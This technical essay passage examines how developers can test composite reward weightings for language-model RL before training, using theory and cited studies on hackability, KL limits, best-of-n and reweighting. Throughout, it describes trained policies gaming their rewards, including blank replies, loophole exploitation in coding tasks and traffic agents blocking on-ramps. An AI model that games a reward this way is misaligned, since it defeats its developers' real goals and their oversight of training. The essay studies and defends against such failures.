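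If the average error over the starting model's outputs is ε, the error on an output with starting probability p can be as large as ε/p. In a small game where every outcome has a probability of at least a few percent, a low ε therefore limits the error on every outcome. But a language model can write an astronomical number of replies, nearly all very improbable, so a low average error puts no useful limit on the error for any one of them.

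Storing more outputs from the same model doesn't solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting model's outputs is an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy, meaning its error may not vanish however much of this data the developer collects. The number of faults in a reward is also a poor guide to the damage they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that a hand-written reward can produce a very poor policy even when correcting it on a few steps would repair it.

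### Ranking outputs and ranking policies

As the example of the crash penalty showed, a reward that orders every outcome correctly can still put policies in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a reward is completely safe to optimize. They call the reward used in training the proxy and the developer's real goal the true reward. Let J(π) be the average reward of policy π. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

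$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, they are unhackable.

The example is hackable at L = 2 even without the blank reply. A policy that always answers with A has an average reward of 1.4 and is always right. A policy that answers with B 90 percent of the time and with C otherwise has a higher average reward, 1.52, but is right only 90 percent of the time.

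Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly all proxy rewards are hackable. If the policy can vary freely, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones, which give no training signal, and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof is short for policies that can be mixed at random. Suppose the two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Using the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise gives a mixture whose value rises steadily under both rewards as λ goes from 0 to 1. Any other policy π has the same value as this mixture at some λ = α under the first reward and at some λ = β under the second. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. So α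 and β must be equal for every policy, and both rewards rank the policies in the same order.

Considering only policies that already score well under the proxy doesn't help, because the theorem covers those too. Finite sets of policies are an exception: for any finite set whose policies don't all behave identically, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward.

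This result is strong as a claim about guarantees, but it reveals little about language models in practice. If the developer cares only about correctness, every weighting with L above zero is hackable, so L = 0.001 fails the test just as L = 50 does, and the test can't help the developer choose between them. The definition also counts pairs of policies that training would never visit in the harmful order. With only the four stored outputs available, maximizing the reward at L = 2 leads to B every time, and B is always correct. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their example is a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change. Its reward would undervalue this, but the robot is very unlikely to find the solution while learning to wash dishes.

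### A correlation that breaks down in training

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers do. They assume that people choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward on ordinary behaviour, so they require only a positive correlation r between the two on the behaviour of a base policy, which here is the starting model. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. A developer can calculate r directly by re-scoring labelled outputs from the starting model, but this correlation can break down when a policy is optimized for the proxy.

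In all five settings tested, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy without restraint lowered the true reward. In a traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. Human drivers who go faster usually get home sooner, but the trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which let the traffic already on the motorway move fast and left everyone else waiting. In the chatbot setting, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The true score fell from 16.4 to 9.2.

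The same paper also has a theorem that favours re-scoring. For single replies it comes to

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here ΔV and ΔR are the changes in average target quality and average reward from the starting model to the trained one, and each σ is a standard deviation over the starting model's outputs. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, taken over the new policy's outputs, minus 1.

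In the example at L = 2, the correlation between reward and correctness is 0.91 if the starting model produces the four stored outputs equally often. A policy that always answers with B raises B's probability from a quarter to one, so χ² is 3. The theorem then guarantees that the share of right answers rises by at least 21 percentage points, and the actual rise is 50. For a policy that always returns a blank, χ² is 9,999, and the theorem guarantees only that correctness falls by no more than 43 standard deviations. This bound is uninformative because correctness can't fall by more than one standard deviation.

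A correlation measured on stored outputs gives some information about the trained model, as long as training mostly shifts probability among outputs that were already common. The theorem assumes a reward with a known correlation and a policy whose χ² someone can measure or limit. Because its guarantee uses only the average correlation, it has to allow for the worst error consistent with that correlation, and real training will often do better than the guarantee.

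### When a small move buys a large reward

Most developers who limit how far a policy moves during training use KL divergence rather than χ². A policy that always answers B has a KL divergence of 1.4 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), and one that always returns a blank has a divergence of 9.2. Because the two measures treat rare outputs very differently, the blank policy has moved about seven times as far as the B policy by KL divergence, but more than 3,000 times as far by χ².

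Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL limit gives no protection under some rewards. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the reward's error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, as with stock-market returns, and light-tailed if that chance shrinks at least exponentially, as with the normal distribution.

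The proof works by raising the probability of very high rewards. A policy that gives total probability 1/t to outputs with a reward above t adds at least about 1 to the average reward, whatever t is. Its KL divergence from the starting model is roughly 1/t times the logarithm of how much more common those outputs have become. With a heavy tail where the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, the divergence is about 0.014 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00003 at t = 1,000,000, so the same gain in reward requires almost no divergence as t grows. With the light tail e⁻ᵗ, it is about 1 nat in both cases. Under a heavy tail, a policy can therefore reach a very high average reward while behaving like the starting model nearly all the time, with no gain in true value.

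The theorem for light-tailed errors is more encouraging. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit. But independence is a strong assumption for a composite reward. In the blank-reply example, the largest errors come with the lowest quality, because the shortest outputs are the most likely to lack an answer. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence is probably why quality falls in experiments with real reward models, even though the models appear light-tailed.

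They examined two open reward models, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens for both and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat for one of them. The scores looked approximately normal, apart from an ambiguous result for one model on random tokens. They also used an optimization method to search for inputs with extreme scores. Giving the best one as 1 percent of replies would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03, so this weakness was not worth exploiting. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible inputs, though, and both models are old and small by current standards.

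A bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail, so this particular failure can't happen to the many composite rewards that consist only of checks with a maximum score. A component without a cap, such as a bonus for every source cited, deserves more suspicion. But a bounded reward can still favor the blank reply, whose brevity score never exceeds 1, because that reply only has to score higher than B.

### The luck of the best weighting

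The second objection is that when many weightings are tested on the same sample, the best score is partly due to luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. This would happen even if training never changed the outputs.

Suppose every weighting has a true pairwise accuracy of 80 percent, and the developer measures it on 200 prompts with one pair each. The standard error is 2.8 percentage points. The best of 16 independent measurements is on average 1.77 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the winner would appear to score about 85 percent. But the scores of weightings tested on the same outputs are far from independent, and an error they all share doesn't affect which one wins. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, the expected overstatement for the best of 16 drops from 5 percentage points to about 1.6. For the best of 1,000 with the same correlation, it is about 2.9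 points.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in a related setting. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Choosing weights should usually be less risky, because the developer selects only a few numbers. In the four-output example, a thousand values of L can produce only three levels of pairwise accuracy (ignoring ties). The risk is greater when a developer fits 20 weights on few prompts.

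Measuring the winner on a held-out half of the prompts removes this bias but makes the estimate noisier. With 100 prompts in each half, the standard error of the final accuracy is 4 points, compared with 2.8 with all 200. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the average bias from a reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of the same problem in language model leaderboards, found that splitting the data left an average error of 0.06 points for the top-ranked model. A correction based on resampling gave smaller errors in individual cases because it set no data aside.

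A held-out set corrects for luck in the sample but not for distribution shift, because both halves come from the starting model and lack the same outputs. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates this problem outside machine learning. Several research teams have used statistical models to decide which city each refugee should move to, then used such models to estimate how many more would find work. In a simulation where no assignment could beat a random one, the standard method still reported a gain of about 60 percent. Bastani and colleagues also prove that reported gains can be false even when the model is accurate and stable on past data and a separate half of the data is kept for evaluation. The model used to choose assignments and the one used to evaluate them can both be wrong in the same direction about rarely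 tried assignments, which the optimizer favours.

Their result shows that the evaluation was faulty, but the published gains could still be real. After they shared their critique, one of the refugee teams re-estimated its gains with a method that doesn't depend on a model and established that they were real.

### Training runs can mislead too

Training with each candidate reward, the alternative to re-scoring stored outputs, tests the reward together with one algorithm and its settings. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues trained agents in a small grid game with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. They then changed one setting, such as the learning rate, and ranked them again. The rank correlation between settings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Among four algorithms,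 tested with 107 rewards, the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

They also asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design a reward for the game, in which the agent has to keep itself fed but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 had already tried another that did much better than their submission under some standard algorithm. Of all participants, 53 percent submitted a reward whose best policy failed to solve the task in at least one layout. Most participants had scored each situation by how good it seemed. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for neither. In some layouts, the best policy under these scores was to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each score looks fairly sensible on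 its own.

This is good evidence for both sides. The drinking agent supports the sceptics, because it shows that plausible scores for separate situations don't reveal what behaviour optimization will produce. But its behaviour depended on collecting a small reward over and over, which a chatbot that earns one reward per reply can't do. The unstable rankings also cast doubt on the sceptics' own remedy, a short trial with a small model, because it may not predict a long run with a large one. The correlations are probably higher for language models, since the game is very simple and the algorithms differ more than two versions of GRPO would.

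Researchers often learn a reward and train a policy at the same time, then judge the reward by that policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that some of these rewards fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. They call for more evaluations that train a new policy on the learned reward.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) argues the opposite, that ranking a large and diverse set of recorded behaviour measures a reward better than training a policy does, because a trained policy reveals only the behaviour that the reward ranks highest. This seems right for describing the reward as a whole, but a developer who is about to train on it cares most about the highest-ranked behaviour. The argument also depends heavily on the recordings being diverse. Adding a blank reply by hand would have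 made the four stored outputs diverse enough, and pairwise accuracy would then have dropped as soon as L passed 1.25.

### What limiting the KL divergence changes

These results show that good scores on stored outputs can't guarantee that the chosen weighting will train a good model, but not that it will train a bad one. The worst cases occur only when the policy moves far from where it started.

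In the blank-reply example, suppose L is still 2 and the starting model returns a blank once in 10,000 replies and the other four outputs equally often. The starting model is right half the time. If the KL divergence can't exceed 1 nat, the policy with the highest composite reward is right about 99 percent of the time and returns a blank about 1 percent of the time, because shifting probability to B raises the reward with less divergence. With a limit of about 5 nats, more than half the replies are blank, and with no limit, they all are. The same weighting is therefore excellent or useless depending on how far training moves the policy from the starting model, and the stored outputs alone aren't enough to tell which.

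Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. With the usual KL penalty, the chatbot's true score rose slightly, from 16.4 to 16.8, instead of falling to 9.2 as it did without a penalty. A χ² penalty gave 16.9. These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the best true score, and a developer who couldn't measure the true reward couldn't have picked it as reliably. Their theorem suggests setting the strength of the χ² penalty to the reward's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), and a developer can estimate both the standard deviation and r from re-scored outputs with labels. In two of the other settings, where the agent takes many steps, the usual penalty brought no clear improvement over the base policy. Small changes at each step could still take the agent to very different states.

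A tight limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model rules out large improvements as well as large failures. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives an upper bound on the gain in average reward, which grows with the square root of the KL divergence, and extends it to the true reward. For developers who train without a KL penalty, as Mistral's team did, agreement on the starting model's outputs is much weaker evidence of how the reward will behave in training.

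Some automated systems already use both kinds of test. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one called CARD, in which a language model writes candidate rewards for a simulated robot. Before training on a new reward, CARD checks whether it ranks successful recordings from earlier rounds above failed ones. The recordings come from policies trained on earlier rewards, so they can include the strange behaviour those rewards produced, but someone still has to notice that it is strange. Two of the paper's authors watched robots trained to walk and crawl, and judged the movement unnatural in all nine policies that had earned over 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward.

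## The case for making stored outputs resemble trained ones

If a developer makes the stored outputs resemble those of a trained policy, they can learn something about how a weighting will behave once training changes the policy. A plain average over the starting model's outputs doesn't show this. The simplest ways are to select the outputs with the highest reward or to count them more heavily in the average. The developer can also generate new outputs that imitate a trained policy, or add bad outputs that the starting model rarely writes. Most of these methods take far less compute than a training run for each weighting. They also test the reward on the outputs it favours, where sceptics expect it to fail.

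### Selecting the best of several outputs

Best-of-n selection requires no training, but it can improve a model about as much as reinforcement learning does. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web. Picking the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

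A developer with N stored outputs to a prompt can estimate the result of best-of-k selection for every k up to N. One way is to draw k of the outputs at random, keep the one with the highest reward, record its target quality, and repeat this many times. But a formula gives the exact average over all possible groups of k. Number the outputs from 1 (lowest reward) to N (highest). Output i wins its group only if the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 outputs below it, so the estimate is

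$$\hat V_k = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}\, V_i$$

where V_i is the target quality of output i. The denominator counts all groups of k, and the numerator counts the groups that output i wins.

The four-output example has six possible pairs. At L = 2, B wins three, A wins two and C wins one, so expected correctness for k = 2 is 5/6. At L = 6, C overtakes A and wins two pairs, which lowers expected correctness to 4/6. The table also shows the result at L = 2 if the developer adds the blank reply to the stored outputs.

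| Stored outputs | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to D, L = 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| A to D, L = 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 | – |
| A to D and the blank reply, L = 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

In the last row, correctness rises and then falls to zero, because mild selection mostly removes C and D while strong selection picks the blank reply. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point where quality starts to fall the hacking threshold. Pairwise accuracy for these five outputs is 67 percent, which shows that the reward has a fault but doesn't show that a little selection would still help.

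The estimate becomes noisy as k approaches N, because the top-ranked output has k/N of the total weight. With N = 32 stored outputs and k = 8, a quarter of a prompt's estimate depends on one output. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise. The same labelled outputs can be reused for every k and every weighting.

### How far selection moves the policy

To compare best-of-n with a planned training run, the developer needs to know how far it moves the policy from the starting model. The usual formula for the KL divergence is

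$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The derivation assumes that no two outputs have the same reward and that each output is very improbable. An output's rank is then a number u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and the starting model's outputs are spread evenly over that range. The best of n outputs ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of its rank is n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n outputs, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

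At n = 32, which some reward-model benchmarks use, the formula gives about 2.5 nats. Many papers treated it as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The paper also showed that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 32 and a δ of one in a million, that is 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long answers but can be far too high when the model only picks a letter in a multiple-choice test.

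Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-32 sampling does. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 outputs per prompt to match that. Best-of-32 therefore previews only the early part of such a run.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can produce different policies even at the same KL divergence. OpenAI found that best-of-n uses a small KL budget more efficiently, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that true reward follows a different curve under each method. A developer can use the best-of-n curve to see whether a weighting begins to fail under mild selection, but training won't necessarily fail at the same number of nats.

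### An image-editing reward tested by selection

In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used best-of-n selection to check a reward before training on it. Their task was image editing, in which a model changes a picture according to a written instruction. They trained a reward model, EditScore, on GPT-4.1's ratings of edited images, and made a steadier version that averages four ratings of each edit. They then had three editing models produce several edits per instruction and used EditScore to choose among them. The averaged version chose better edits than the single rating. Of the three models, OmniGen2 had the most to gain from selection, so they chose it for reinforcement learning.

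The table gives OmniGen2's score on an image-editing benchmark after training with different rewards. The Qwen models are general-purpose models that can read images.

| Reward used in training | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.42 |
| EditScore-7B, four ratings averaged | 6.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.73 |

Training on EditScore improved the model, as expected from the selection test. The averaged version also trained a better model than the single rating, the same order as in the selection test. But that test did not include the Qwen rewards, so nobody knows whether it would have predicted their weaker results.

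Selection was less useful for predicting how much each editing model would gain. When Luo and colleagues trained a second editor, Flux-Kontext-dev, its score rose by 0.72, from 6.15 to 6.87. OmniGen2 gained only 0.40, although selection had shown that it had more room for improvement. With a different training algorithm, OmniGen2 reached 7.21. Changing the algorithm therefore made a larger difference than replacing the Qwen2.5-VL-72B reward with EditScore, and a selection test can't measure an algorithm's effect.

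The test was also not fully independent of the reward. EditScore rates images under a scheme called VIEScore, and the team also used VIEScore to measure the selected images, so an error in the scheme could affect both the reward and the test. Their later comparison of two versions of EditScore was less exposed to this problem because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both judged the trained models.

In that comparison, one version learned from GPT-4.1's ratings and the other from GPT-5's. Their pairwise accuracy was almost identical, at 63.7 and 63.8 percent, but the GPT-4.1 version's scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2.87 against 2.53. The model trained with that version was also slightly better, scoring 6.38 against 6.29 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 5.83 against 5.77 with GPT-5. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the wider spread. That is plausible, but the differences are small,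 and another pair of training runs might reverse them.

### Weighting outputs by their reward

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so in the four-output example it gives the same result for every L between 0 and 5. Weighting the outputs by the size of their reward can separate these values. The right weights follow from the KL-penalized objective, where β is the strength of the penalty. For one prompt, the policy that maximizes it is

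$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Researchers call this tilting the starting model towards the reward. To prove that π* is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_start(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective for any policy π gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

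The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero when π is π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But a developer can estimate what π* would do from outputs that the starting model has already written. The sample already reflects the starting probabilities, so each output needs only the factor e^(R/β), divided by the total so that the weights add up to one:

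$$w_i = \frac{e^{R_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\beta}}$$

These are self-normalized importance weights. The estimate of any behaviour under π* is the weighted sum of the outputs' values for that behaviour, such as their correctness, their length, or 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

At L = 2 and β = 0.5, the weights of A, B, C and D are 0.35, 0.52, 0.10 and 0.03. Expected correctness is the combined weight of A and B, 0.86, compared with 0.5 for the starting model. The same calculation separates three values of L that all have perfect pairwise accuracy:

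| L | Expected correctness | Expected brevity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 4.9 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

A developer can now see how much correctness a policy would lose for each gain in brevity, at least if the policy reaches the optimum at this β.

Real training may stop short of that optimum or overshoot it, and some runs have no KL penalty. In these cases, the developer can use β to set how far the policy moves and calculate the results at several values. The KL divergence of the weighted sample is the sum of w log(Nw) over a prompt's N outputs, and it can't exceed log N. With eight outputs per prompt, weighting can represent a policy at most 2.1 nats away. Representing one 10 nats away would take at least 22,000 outputs per prompt.

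Khalaf and colleagues found a close link between this method and best-of-n. Their Best-of-Poisson method generates one output plus a random number drawn from a Poisson distribution, then keeps the output with the highest reward. When the resulting policy and the tilted policy have the same average reward, their KL divergences are within 0.007 nats of each other. A developer could thus approximate the tilted policy by averaging best-of-k estimates over a Poisson distribution of k. However, this result assumes that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which usually means replacing each reward with its percentile. That removes the differences in size that separated the three values of L, so the rewards themselves are better for choosing weights.

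### When a few outputs have most of the weight

As β falls, the weights concentrate on fewer outputs and the estimate becomes noisier. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals N if all N outputs have the same weight and 1 if one output has all the weight. In the example at L = 2 and β = 0.5, it is 2.5, so the estimate is roughly as noisy as a plain average of two or three outputs.

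A low effective sample size is a useful warning, but the estimate can be wrong even when the effective sample size is high. Suppose L is 2 and the starting model returns a blank reply once in 1,000 outputs, with the rest split equally among the other four outputs. The table compares the tilted policy's true correctness with the estimate from a large sample that happens to contain no blanks.

| β | Share of blank replies after tilting | True correctness | Estimate without a stored blank |
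|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 92% | 0.08 | 1.00 |

A sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37 percent chance of containing no blank reply. In that case, the effective sample size at β = 0.05 is about 260, which seems adequate even though the estimate is almost entirely wrong. If the sample contains one blank reply, that output receives 92 percent of the weight and the effective sample size falls to 1.2. The effective sample size therefore reveals the problem only if the sample already contains the output that causes it. Reweighting cannot recover an output that was never stored, because it only changes the weights of outputs in the file. Best-of-k estimates have the same limit.

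### Generating outputs that preview a trained policy

A developer can get round part of this limit by generating new outputs in a way that imitates a trained policy. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, do this with the starting model and one trained model. Once they have trained a model with penalty β, they can imitate a model trained with a different penalty, β/λ, without training it:

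$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi^*_{\beta}(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The ratio in brackets is proportional to e^(R/β), because training with penalty β reweights the starting model's outputs by that factor. Raising the ratio to the power λ changes the factor to e^(λR/β), which corresponds to training with penalty β/λ.

Applying the formula to whole texts would again require a sum over every possible text, so Liu and colleagues apply it to one token at a time. Both models give each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The method adds λ times the trained model's logit to (1 − λ) times the starting model's, then draws the next token from the result. Setting λ to 0 gives the starting model, setting it to 1 gives the trained model, and values above 1 approximate a model trained with a weaker penalty.

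This method could expose blank replies before a full training run does. A cautious run at β = 0.5 raises blanks only from 0.1 to 0.5 percent of outputs, which a developer could easily miss. Setting λ to 10 imitates training at β = 0.05, where 92 percent of outputs would be blank. The method amplifies changes the first run has made, so it works only if that run has already made blank replies more probable.

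Liu and colleagues compared their previews with retrained models. In one test, a small model was rewarded for writing summaries of a particular length, and the previewed and retrained models wrote summaries of similar lengths. As λ rose, both earned more of the length reward but wrote worse summaries. In a more realistic test, a larger model learned from human preferences to summarize Reddit posts, with β = 0.1. The team previewed penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01 and had another language model judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The previews suggested that a weaker penalty would work better, and retraining confirmed it.

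High values of λ can also produce garbled text. In a task of rewriting arguments in natural prose, λ = 2 reduced invented claims, but at λ = 5 the output copied the arguments word for word and included stray characters. The copying looks like reward hacking, which a model trained with a weak penalty might also learn. The stray characters may come from applying the formula one token at a time. A developer who sees a strange preview therefore can't be sure that training would produce the same problems. Previewing also doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, because two models run at once.

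This method mainly tests the strength of the KL penalty, but Liu and colleagues note that it extends to weighted sums of rewards. If a developer trains one model per component, all with the same β, the ratio of each trained model's probabilities to the starting model's stands for that component's reward. Raising each ratio to the power of its component's weight and multiplying the results previews any weighting. Two training runs, one for correctness and one for brevity, would be enough to preview every value of L. But training on a component such as brevity alone is dangerous, because the model may learn to return nothing but blanks and would then provide little information about which of two real answers is briefer.

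Other methods require no trained model. In soft best-of-n, the starting model generates n new candidates and the developer draws one with probability proportional to e^(R/β), the same factor as in the importance weights. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) adds a temperature, which can make the starting model favour its most probable outputs before any reward is applied. This matters for a preview because some of the improvement after training may come from this sharpening alone. In one of the paper's tests, which used no reward, a model answered 63.4 percent of science questions correctly when it sampled answers and 66.1 percent when it always chose the most probable one.

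Wang and colleagues also fit the weights of several scores. They generate candidates for about 200 questions with known answers, then adjust the weights so that the tilted choice among the candidates is right as often as possible. Mu and colleagues' hinge loss, by contrast, penalizes every pair that a reward ranks wrongly or by too small a margin, even if a tilted policy would rarely produce either output. On school maths problems, with scores from four small language models, Wang and colleagues' method usually gave better answers than best-of-n with any single score or with a plain sum. When the strongest of the four models wrote the candidates, every method improved the answers only slightly.

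The fit needs labels that cover everything the developer wants. In the four-output example, with the weight on correctness fixed at 1, the fit would set L to exactly 0, because the labels measure only correctness and brevity doesn't help predict it. The fit can also produce negative weights. When Wang and colleagues made a reward that picked the right answer less often than guessing would, the fit gave it a negative weight and used it to rule answers out. A negative weight is sensible for choosing among existing answers but risky in a training reward, because a policy could learn to score badly on a poor measure in many ways that have nothing to do with being right.

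### Reusing outputs from earlier training runs

Many developers have trained similar models, so they already have outputs that the starting model would rarely write. For example, if an earlier run ended in blank replies, its log will contain many of them. By adding these outputs to the stored sample, developers can detect the fault directly with pairwise accuracy.

Using them in an estimate of the tilted policy takes one more step, because they did not come from the starting model. Each output's weight needs a correction for how often the earlier policy wrote it:

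$$w_i \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\; e^{R_i/\beta}$$

where q is the policy that wrote the output. Suppose half of a log's 1,000 outputs are blank and the rest are divided equally among A, B, C and D. If the starting model returns a blank once in 1,000 outputs, each blank gets a correction of 0.002 and each other output gets about 2. At L = 2 and β = 0.05, the estimate is again 92 percent blanks, but now the effective sample size is about 570, and the log is practically certain to contain the blank reply.

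The correction works less well for long outputs. If the earlier policy gave each token 1 percent more probability than the starting model does, the ratio for a 1,000-token output would be about 21,000. A few outputs may then have nearly all the weight. For long reasoning, it is probably better to use old outputs only to check the order of rewards, and not to estimate how common those outputs would become.

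Earlier runs also show how quickly a fault spreads. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built a simulator that learns this from past runs. They trained models on programming tasks with two known loopholes and recorded whether each output was correct, exploited a loophole or did neither. For each prompt, SimHack stores the probabilities of these three outcomes. It draws a simulated batch, updates the probabilities as the past runs suggest training would, and repeats.

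Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when at least half of a 4-billion-parameter model's outputs would exploit a loophole under each of eight new training recipes. The median predicted step was off by 11.3 percent on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.85. Predictions based on five real training runs with each recipe were less accurate, with an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67, because repeated runs of the same recipe varied a lot.

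They also found that the starting model's rate of exploiting loopholes did not determine how soon that rate reached one half. In some cases, a model that exploited loopholes more often at the start took longer to reach that point. This is evidence against judging a recipe only by how common a fault is in the stored outputs.

However, SimHack needs a detector for the fault, so it can't predict a fault that nobody has noticed. The experiments varied model size, the order of prompts, the number of outputs per prompt and the learning rate, but not the weights in a composite reward. A developer choosing weights would probably need past runs with several weightings, and might not have them.

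### Searching for outputs that the reward misjudges

A developer without old logs can write bad outputs by hand, such as a blank reply, a copy of the question, an answer that lists every option, or a page of repeated text. These take a few minutes to make, and each could exploit a common reward component. Scoring them alongside the stored outputs is easy, but it covers only faults that someone has thought of.

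*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) automates the search with a method called REFORM, which looks for two kinds of mistake in a reward model that scores safety and helpfulness. To find bad answers that score too high, REFORM starts with a policy trained on reversed human preferences, so its answers are usually bad. At each step, it picks one of the policy's most probable next tokens that gives the text so far a high reward, with a second term to keep the writing fluent. To find good answers that score too low, it starts with a well-behaved policy and picks tokens that lower the reward. It keeps an answer only if the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of a stored answer to the same prompt.

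Bad answers with high scores are the dangerous ones in training, because a policy can learn to produce them. Random changes to the text and suggestions from a language model could already find such answers. REFORM's advantage over these simpler methods was in finding good answers with low scores. A developer who mainly worries about reward hacking could reasonably try the simpler methods first.

Pathmanathan and Huang then used the mistakes to repair the reward model. They searched for variants of 5 percent of the original training pairs, added the corrected examples and trained the reward model again. They tested it on harmful text with extra padding, capital letters, repeated phrases and misspellings. These changes generally reduced the repaired model's accuracy less than the original's, except with capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on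 one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other. A policy trained on the repaired reward with PPO nevertheless produced less harmful answers, according to a Gemini judge.

The original reward model was slightly more accurate on ordinary pairs, so a developer who looked only at that accuracy would have preferred it. This supports adding difficult outputs to the test, though it is only one comparison, and the search both revealed the reward model's mistakes and changed its training data.

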